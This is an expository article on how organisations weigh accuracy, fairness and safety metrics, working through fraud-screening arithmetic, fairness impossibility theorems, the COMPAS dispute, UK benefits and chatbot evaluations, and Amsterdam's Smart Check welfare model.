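# How organisations choose among accuracy, fairness and safety metrics when these conflict

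## What accuracy, fairness and safety metrics measure, and how they conflict

Organisations usually judge an artificial intelligence system by several metrics. Accuracy metrics measure how often the system is right. Fairness metrics compare its results across groups of people, such as those of different ages or nationalities. Safety metrics measure how often the system produces harmful outputs and how often safeguards stop them. A change that improves one metric can worsen another, so someone has to decide which matters more. Much of that work falls to the deployer, which is the organisation that uses a model in a product or service. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and one company can be both.

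A benefits office might use one assistant to screen claims for fraud and answer claimants' questions. In the UK, separate systems already do these two jobs, and the same counting applies to both. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment by the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and refers the riskiest to an official. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses published government guidance to answer questions. The first system is an ordinary predictive model, while the chatbot is built on Anthropic's large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own.

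### Counting right and wrong

Suppose the office screens 1,000 claims from two groups and later learns the truth about every one.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Fraudulent, missed | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Legitimate, flagged | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Legitimate, cleared | 510 | 280 | 790 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 claims, 140 are fraudulent, so the base rate, the share of cases that have the property being predicted, is 14%. The system flags 175 claims, of which 105 are fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 60%, and the remaining 40% is the false discovery rate. Its recall, the share of fraudulent claims that it flags, is 105 out of 140, or 75%. The false positive rate is the 70 wrongly flagged claims divided by the 860 legitimate ones, or 8.1%. Dividing the same 70 by all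 1,000 claims gives the false positive share, 7%. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the system sorts correctly, is 89.5%, but a system that flagged nothing would score 86%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| False positive share | 5% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 12.5% | 25% |

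The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags. Dividing it by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio, here 0.5 for group A. In hiring, a low ratio is a disadvantage, but here it favours group A because being selected means being flagged for fraud. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system catches the same share of fraud in each, but an honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. When base rates differ, no imperfect system can equalise precision, recall and the false positive rate at once, as discussed in the next section.

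Many systems first give each case a score, then use the score to decide whether to flag it. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate in every group, so that about 70% of the cases scored 70% have the property. Suppose the system gave every flagged claim a score of 60% and every cleared claim 4%. The score would be calibrated for flagged claims, because 60% of them are fraudulent in both groups, but not for cleared claims. Overall, 35 of the 825 cleared claims (about 4%) are fraudulent, but the rate is 2.9% in group A and 6.7% in group B.

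DWP compares groups by selection rate (the share of requests referred to an official) and precision (the share of those referrals that are correct). It divides each group's figure by the largest group's, so ratios can exceed 1, and it calls any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 notable. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 were referred 2.80 times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct 0.58 times as often. For non-UK nationals the ratios were 2.27 and 0.97. DWP saw minimal concerns of discrimination, kept the model running and said it would retrain it. If non-UK nationals' referrals are correct about as often as UK nationals', and there are 2.27 times as many per request, then wrongful referrals per request are also about 2.3 times as common. The median delay for legitimate claimants was one day.

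The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into the model and took no further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) cites DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That assurance concerns the model's inputs, whereas the 2.27 figure measures its results. The University of Toronto's lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* explain that leaving a characteristic out of a model may not remove its influence on the results, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

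The same four-cell table applies to safety, with harmful requests in place of fraudulent claims and blocking in place of flagging. A miss is then harmful compliance, in which the system gives harmful content that it should have refused, and a false positive is over-refusal, in which it blocks a harmless request. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate answer and that the safeguards stopped them all. Recall was therefore perfect on the attempts the team counted. The post does not give a matching false positive rate, which matters because a chatbot that blocked every question would also have stopped all 508 attempts.

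### Where scores come from

In the table, the office knew the truth about each claim, but real offices seldom do. DWP counts a referral as correct when an official refuses the payment, so its "precision" measures how often officials agree with the model's referrals. DWP withholds the risk rating from those officials and mixes in randomly chosen requests, which guards against their simply following the model. But if the model and the official make the same mistake, the referral still counts as correct. The refusal is a proxy, which is a quantity measured in place of the thing one cares about.

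Language models are harder to measure because a question can have many good answers. The cheapest approach is a test set, a fixed list of questions with approved answers. The Open Data Institute tested leading models on more than 22,000 synthetic citizens' questions, which it matched to authoritative answers from GOV.UK. The more closely the questions resemble those that claimants ask, the better such a score predicts performance in real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published test sets for language models and found that 12.3% used only data that happened to be at hand, while another 27.0% did so in part. It gives the example of a no-calculator exam that uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high mark does not predict performance on larger numbers.

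Of the test sets that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition; the reviewers cite "harmlessness" as one example. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of it. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and scores on tests of different abilities should not all rise and fall together.

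Human raters can judge open-ended answers, but they are expensive, so samples stay small. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reported that its government assistant was 95% accurate on English questions and 94% on French, after experts evaluated 800 trial questions. A one-point gap is well within what chance would produce, however the 800 questions were split between the languages. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of test sets came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

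Accuracy scores also depend on the standard raters apply. Assessors at the Government Digital Service call an answer accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many "inaccurate" answers cover only part of the question. The chatbot's designers chose to give partial answers where the guidance does not supply a complete one. This helps claimants but may lower the accuracy figure. The figure rose from 76% to 90% across all topics, but an average can hide low accuracy on one topic. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle called the chatbot's tax answers misleading, particularly on childcare; the government disputes this.

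Because experts are slow and expensive, many teams have another language model grade the answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six such judges on the same answers, all of them smaller or older than today's leading models. The judges' safety verdicts were fairly close on violence and similar subjects. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, only one judge marked most answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

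High agreement can mislead. Another judge gave matching safety verdicts on advice answers in six languages 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Verdicts will nearly always match if a judge calls almost every answer safe.

The remaining source is users. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different users at random and compares what they do. This captures real behaviour, but a claimant may press thumbs-up on a wrong answer because it was clear and confident. Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, measured accuracy in a randomised trial of how seeing AI-generated answers affected the answers of 125 benefits caseworkers. The client questions were hypothetical, so the result is still a proxy for performance with real clients.

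### What a threshold implies about costs

At some point a score has to become an action. The threshold is the score above which the system acts, for example by flagging a claim or blocking a request. To find the best one, let *p* be the probability of harm, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed harm, and count correct decisions as free. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

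(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001) set out the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, as well as money. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and the office should check even claims that are very probably honest. A worked medical case in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses a ratio of four to one, which gives a threshold of 20%. The threshold is 50% only when both errors cost the same.

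The rule also works in reverse, since a threshold *t* is the best choice only if a miss is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm. A team that leaves the threshold at 50% in effect treats the two errors as equally bad, even if nobody discussed it. Software can build in that assumption by default. In *The What-If Tool* (2019), a program for probing models, the cost ratio between the two errors is 1.0 unless the user changes it.

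*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking models by accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful. In its survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, accuracy was the dominant metric outside healthcare.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the office lowers its threshold and now flags 300 claims, 125 of them fraudulent. Accuracy falls from 89.5% to 81%. The office misses 15 frauds instead of 35 but raises 105 more false alarms, so the less accurate setting is better if a miss does more than 5.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which covers detecting an irregular heartbeat, replaces the usual threshold of 0.5 with one that falls from 0.38 to 0.22 as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to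 5.5%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer-security alerts.

The hard part is putting numbers on the costs. DWP told a parliamentary committee that its model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years through about 7,000 rejected requests, or at most about £700 a request. If a wrongful referral cost £70 (an invented figure), the threshold would be 70 / 770, or about 9%. But the £700 is taxpayers' money, while part of the £70 represents a claimant's extra day without money, and the formula doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

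The rule also needs calibrated scores. A safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them, may score a batch of requests at 0.9 when far fewer than nine in ten are harmful. Its owner must then correct the scores or choose a threshold by testing it on cases with known answers. The rule also treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for limited staff. If officials have time for only 100 checks, they check the 100 highest-scoring cases, and the threshold depends on staffing regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

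### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts between metrics are mathematical. For a given set of scores, lowering the threshold can raise recall but can never reduce the number of false alarms. The conflict between fairness measures when groups have different base rates is also mathematical. Better models reduce these conflicts, but only a perfect model would remove them, so the organisation has to choose which metrics to prioritise.

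Other conflicts depend on the models and data available at the time. The Government Digital Service reports a trade-off "right now" between speed and accuracy, because the newest models were more powerful but slower. It put accuracy first and accepted an average of 10.7 seconds per answer, although satisfaction rose in tests when the team simulated faster replies. An equally accurate but faster model would end that conflict, so such decisions are worth revisiting whenever the models change. The team's rule was that each revision should improve at least one of six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reputational safety, without compromising the others. This rule works only while the team can still improve one criterion without worsening another.

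The remaining conflicts come from limited time and money. Users liked seeing an answer appear as the model writes it, but offering this means redesigning some of the chatbot's safeguards, which is possible but competes with other work. The Government Digital Service calls the redesign a substantial piece of work. DWP could demand evidence from every applicant but rejects this as inefficient. Missing data also limit DWP's analysis. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could compare, because too few of the claimants flagged as high-risk had answered its optional equality questions.

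It is not always obvious which kind of conflict an organisation faces. DWP treats the figures for non-UK nationals as an inconsistency that retraining should reduce. But group B in the table, which has a higher base rate, shows the same pattern of a higher referral rate at equal precision. If fraud is more common among requests that give a non-UK nationality (DWP points out that fraudsters misstate their circumstances), retraining cannot close the gap in referrals without making another metric worse. If it is not, the model is catching a much smaller share of the fraud among UK nationals, and retraining might well help. The two published ratios fit either explanation. To find out which is right, DWP would need to estimate the base rate in each group, which it could do from the random samples it already sends to officials.

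## Why fairness measures conflict with one another, and how Amsterdam chose one

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending using a questionnaire that covers past arrests, work, housing, drug use and similar matters, but not race. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, called the tool biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and among those who did, it had labelled white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants.

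Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the predictions were equally accurate for both groups, and other researchers found that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in each group. The reporters had compared false positive rates and recall, while the tool's defenders compared precision and calibration. Both sides could be right about their figures, because an imperfect tool is very unlikely to pass both comparisons when the groups reoffend at different rates.

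### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no flag

Take a group in which a share *p* of people have the property that a system looks for. If the system's recall is TPR, its correct flags cover *p* × TPR of the group. If its precision is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the system flags wrongly, and dividing that by the 1 − *p* who lack the property gives the false positive rate:

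FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, and *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) starts from it. Only the first factor contains the base rate. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, the other factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ.

Suppose 30% of one group and 15% of another commit fraud, and a system has a precision of 60% and a recall of 70% in both. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, it catches 210 of the 300 fraudsters and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 honest people, a false positive rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 in the second, it catches 105 of 150 fraudsters and wrongly flags 70 of 850 honest people, a rate of 8.2%. The office can make the false positive rates equal, but then precision, recall or both will differ between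 the groups.

| What the office equalises | What differs | Group with 30% fraud | Group with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (60%) and recall (70%) | False positive rate | 20% | 8.2% |
| Recall (70%) and false positive rate (20%) | Precision | 60% | 38% |
| Precision (60%) and false positive rate (8.2%) | Recall | 29% | 70% |

The choice of measure determines who is harmed by errors. In the top row, honest people in the first group are wrongly checked more often than those in the second. In the middle row, most flags in the second group are mistakes. In the bottom row, the office misses 71% of the fraud in the first group. COMPAS resembles the top row because its precision was roughly equal for two groups with different recorded rates of rearrest.

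Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate. The formula applies to whatever labels the organisation has, so unequal base rates in the data necessarily produce unequal measures, whether or not those base rates are true.

### The same conflict in scores

Judges and officials often see a score instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the property being predicted get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who lack it. The second condition corresponds to equal recall, and the third to equal false positive rates.

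The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the property and *y* the average score of people who lack it. If the scores are calibrated, 100 people scored 70% have a combined score of 70, which is also the number of them who have the property. The same holds at every other score, which means that the average score in a group equals its base rate, *p*. But the average is also a mixture of *x* and *y*, weighted by the number of people of each kind:

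*p* = *xp* + *y*(1 − *p*)

Unless *x* is 1, this rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is too, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. This is perfect prediction, because everyone who has the property scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

Suppose 30% of one group and 15% of another commit fraud, and calibrated scores average 60% for fraudsters in both groups. Honest people's scores then average 17% in the first group and 7% in the second. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a caseworker's estimates of risk.

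Requiring equal selection rates does not resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if two groups have different base rates, their average scores cannot be both equal and calibrated, because calibrated scores average to each group's base rate. Even a system that classified everyone correctly would flag a larger share of the group with the higher fraud rate.

### Exceptions and approximate fairness

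The two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Equal base rates make it possible, but not certain, that a system will meet all the conditions. An office could then meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that would be useless for deciding whom to check. Strictly, there is a third exception for flags, which is a system that never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of fraud in each. Treated as scores, its flags would still not be calibrated, because a larger share of unflagged people would be fraudsters in one group than in the other.

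Few organisations need exact equality, however. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if their conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues argue that "nearly" leaves more room than people assume. They let each measure differ between groups by a set tolerance and work out which combinations of error rates remain possible. An office can do this before it builds anything, because the calculation needs only the base rates and the tolerances.

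Allowing small differences in precision and recall between two groups can remove much of the difference in their false positive rates. Suppose the groups' base rates are 30% and 20%, and the office accepts gaps of up to five percentage points on each measure. If both groups have precision of 60% and recall of 70%, their false positive rates are 20% and 11.7%, a gap of 8.3 points. If precision is instead 62.5% in the first group and 57.5% in the second, and recall is 67.5% and 72.5%, the false positive rates become 17.4% and 13.4%, and all three gaps are within the limit.

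That calculation shows that the numbers are consistent, but not that anyone could train such a model. Bell and colleagues therefore searched for models on five real datasets and found many that met three supposedly incompatible conditions within a small margin. They found more such models when an organisation could act on only a few cases, for example by offering a limited number of loans or interviews. This fits the formula because flagging fewer people lowers recall and shrinks both the false positive rates and the gap between them.

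A fairness tolerance set in percentage points can hide a large relative difference when the property being predicted is rare. Suppose 2% of requests to a chatbot are harmful in one language and 1% in another, and a safety classifier has a precision of 60% and a recall of 70% in both. It blocks 0.95% of harmless requests in the first language and 0.47% in the second. The gap is under half a percentage point, but harmless requests are blocked about twice as often in the first language. DWP's ratios, described in the previous section, would show this difference. An organisation that accepts approximate fairness therefore has to decide whether to state its limit as a gap or as a ratio.

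Another reply keeps exact calibration but equalises only one kind of error between the groups. In the equation for *x* and *y*, the office can fix *x* at the same value in both groups and let *y* vary. Pleiss and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), showed that calibration is compatible with only one such constraint on errors, and that meeting it does no better than randomising a share of an existing model's predictions. The office would ignore useful information about randomly chosen people in one group, so that its scores for that group became as poor as its scores for the other. An honest claimant could lose a low score this way, and the office would find that hard to explain to them.

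### Which measures matter morally

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that, of eleven measures researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness, at most one, calibration within groups, is actually required. If he is right, the theorems pose no dilemma, because fairness does not require the measures that conflict with calibration.

His argument rests on a thought experiment. Forty people each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and are randomly assigned to two rooms. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten coins have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. The predictor uses the chance on each label as its score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 50%. No predictor could do better, and this one does not use information about which room a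 person is in.

Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor's false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, its precision is 75% in room A and 60% in room B, and it misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B. Only calibration holds in both rooms. The other ten measures differ because room B has more coins that are close to even, which are harder to predict. Nobody in room B was treated unfairly because of the room, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a predictor unfair.

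Hedden accepts that race and gender differ from rooms because they shape people's lives and influence the facts on which a model bases its predictions. He also allows that a gap in error rates can be evidence of a problem, such as a model relying on a proxy for race. He argues only that a difference in false positive rates does not by itself show that a model is biased. An organisation still has reason to investigate the difference.

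Calibration is also a weak protection on its own. Hedden considers a version in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and coins in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 10% for everyone in room A and 30% for everyone in room B. The equivalent in a benefits office would be to score claimants purely by nationality. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration, though he allows that such a case may be a real dilemma.

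Hedden's argument also concerns predictions, not the decisions based on them. Perfectly fair predictions may still lead officials to investigate mostly one group, and a government may want to spread that burden differently. Hedden suggests that the better response may then be to change how officials act on the predictions, or to change the social conditions behind them. A deployer would then need to ask how much harm a wrongful flag does and who should bear it, rather than whether the model is fair.

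### Fairness in open-ended text

All of these measures assume a fixed set of outputs and a right answer for each case, but a chatbot's reply to a question about childcare costs has neither. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot guarantee even one demanding fairness measure across everything people do with the model, so the difficulty goes beyond conflict between measures.

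One reason is that developers cannot keep group membership out of the model. A lender can delete the "gender" column from its data, but even that may not settle the matter. After married couples reported that Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than husbands, Goldman Sachs told customers that it did not use gender, and the dispute continued. Free text has no such column, and deleting words that reveal a person's group can also remove useful information. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without "Portugal", the sentence loses the hint that she went to Brazil and could speak the language. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location or gender from text that never states them.

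The same model may rank job applications in one office and explain tax rules in another. The groups, the harms and the suitable measure differ between these uses, so a good result in one is weak evidence about the other. Products also combine several models, and a product built from fair models is not necessarily fair. For example, a chatbot might answer two groups of users equally well while its safety classifier blocks one group more often.

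Researchers have mostly measured associations instead, for instance by checking whether a model writes more negative text about one religion than another, or gives different yes-or-no advice to users who state their gender. Anthis and colleagues accept that such tests are informative but deny that a gap of zero would establish fairness. Similarly, few people would call a lender fair merely because it approved equal shares of men and women.

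Wang, Phan and colleagues show in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that a gap of zero between groups can be the wrong target. The US military draft applies only to men, so a model that answers questions about it identically for men and women is mistaken. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether ten models could tell when groups call for different treatment, and found that common methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. An organisation that scores its chatbot on identical treatment would count some correct answers as failures.

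The claim that fairness is impossible applies mainly to the general-purpose model, and so to its developer. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in a specific context, and a deployer that has fixed the context can often calculate fairness measures again. The benefits office can ask experts to mark its chatbot's answers to English and Welsh questions by the same standard, then compare the two accuracy figures. If it uses a language model to decide which claims need checking, the output is a flag, and the formula applies as it does to any other model.

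*Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, describes a guideline on using fairness methods in profiling algorithms. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, worked on the guideline with nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including public agencies, universities and campaign groups. The guideline is not binding, and Weerts argues that fighting discrimination takes much more than the methods it covers. Amsterdam had already tried those methods on its welfare applicants.

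### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a predictive model, not a language model, but few organisations have documented a choice between fairness measures so thoroughly. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers were screening them by hand and passing suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them justified, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also knew that a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had played a part in a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

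The Smart Check model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. With calibrated scores, that threshold would make sense if a wrongful investigation were about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. But Smart Check's scores were not well calibrated. More than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

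The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the project, but its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's comments led the designers to drop age and other variables. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. The council represented the people most exposed to wrongful flags, but it could not stop the project.

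To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reviewed the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' code on its own data and returned the totals.

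| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong. An official who wanted to defend the model could have quoted only the false discovery rate.

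The measures are also linked, because the false positive share equals the selection rate (the share of applicants flagged) multiplied by the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong). For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.69%, which matches the published 13.70% apart from rounding. Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30% more often, even though a smaller share of their flags were wrong, because they were flagged much more often overall.

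The base rates can also be calculated from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of people who had done nothing that warranted an investigation, which was 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants. The base rates in these data were therefore about 60% and 47%, and because they differ, the impossibility results apply. Both are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice, which is a reason not to read the table as a forecast for ordinary applicants.

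#### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, a choice that depended on a judgement about harm and could not be derived from the formula. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials considered what a groundless investigation does to a person and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because it focused on the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

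The measure has a weakness, though, because it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation. If the city had brought the share to exactly 15% in both groups, with base rates of 60% and 47%, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation as a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

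City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses a set of questions to help staff choose a suitable measure. For actions that can hurt people, the last question is whose risk the team most wants to equalise. "Everyone in the group" leads to false positive share, "people we act against" to the false discovery rate, and "people we should leave alone" to the false positive rate. The handbook adds that false positive share is useful when a team lacks data on the other outcomes, since it requires only the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group. The false positive rate also requires the number of honest people who were not flagged, which an office cannot be sure of if it never investigates unflagged people. Officials did not give missing data as their reason for choosing false positive share for Smart Check. The city had figures for every outcome in its tests, although its "true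 negatives" were people whom Smart Check had not flagged and caseworkers had seen no need to investigate.

An error in the handbook shows how easily teams can confuse these measures. The handbook correctly describes "equalised odds" as equal recall and equal false positive rates, but it prints the formula for precision. A team that relied on the formula would be testing for equal precision, the competing measure in the COMPAS dispute, instead of equalised odds.

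#### The reweighting

The first results were poor on the chosen measure. Besides the gap for non-Dutch applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

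The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, so the model was less likely to treat facts associated with such a nationality as warning signs. A company that builds on another firm's language model usually cannot do this, because it does not control the training data.

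After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Pulitzer Center reports that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. The city had corrected only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes.

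#### The pilot

In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry says the live pilot ran from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

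The bias reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and its flags were correct barely more often than those of caseworkers. It is unclear how reliable that last comparison is, because the published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel.

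Amsterdam equalised one measure on its test data and then lost that equality on new applicants. The impossibility results do not explain this failure, because they concern equalising several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data, and notes that a higher threshold would have fixed it. It has no equally simple explanation for the reversal. Chance may have contributed. By a rough calculation, a 22% gap between men and women in 1,600 applications could be due to chance unless the model wrongly flagged at least about 150 of each. A chatbot that passes a fairness test on prepared questions can also fail it with real users, so a deployer needs to repeat the measurement on enough live cases to tell a real gap from chance.

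Staff wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

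Screening went back to the caseworkers, who, according to the city's own evidence, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern that had appeared in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, observed that stopping the model also meant choosing a biased process. Amsterdam had held the model to a fairness standard that it did not apply to its caseworkers. The city promised a report on bias among them but postponed it several times.

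### Does closing one gap always widen another?

The theorems show that an imperfect model cannot bring all the gaps to zero when base rates differ, but they do not prevent all the gaps from shrinking. Lighthouse Reports claims more than this when it generalises from the reweighting that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias" on another, and calls this mathematically guaranteed under the same condition.

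Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose a better model had halved both the wrongful flags and the misses in each group, with the base rates unchanged.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | Model with half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
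| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Recall | 14.8 points | 7.4 points |

Every gap narrows, including the two that Lighthouse Reports expects to move in opposite directions. A perfect model would close all of them except the gap in selection rates, which would equal the 12.7-point difference between the base rates.

The statement does describe what tends to happen when an organisation adjusts a model without improving it. If the city had required a higher score before flagging non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged fewer of them, and their selection rate, false positive share and false positive rate would have moved towards those of Dutch applicants. But the remaining flags would probably have been correct more often. Flags against non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than those against Dutch applicants, so the gap in the false discovery rate would have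 grown. Even then, only one of these four measures would have got worse.

The gap for parents widened with this particular model and these weights, but no theorem requires a model that is fairer by nationality to be less fair to parents. The city could have looked for other weights if it had been measuring the effect. An organisation that accepts the whack-a-mole account may stop looking for improvements that are still available, such as more reliable labels or more informative facts about applicants. Reweighting provided neither, because it changed only how much the existing cases counted.

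## How much accuracy fairness costs, and who must prove it

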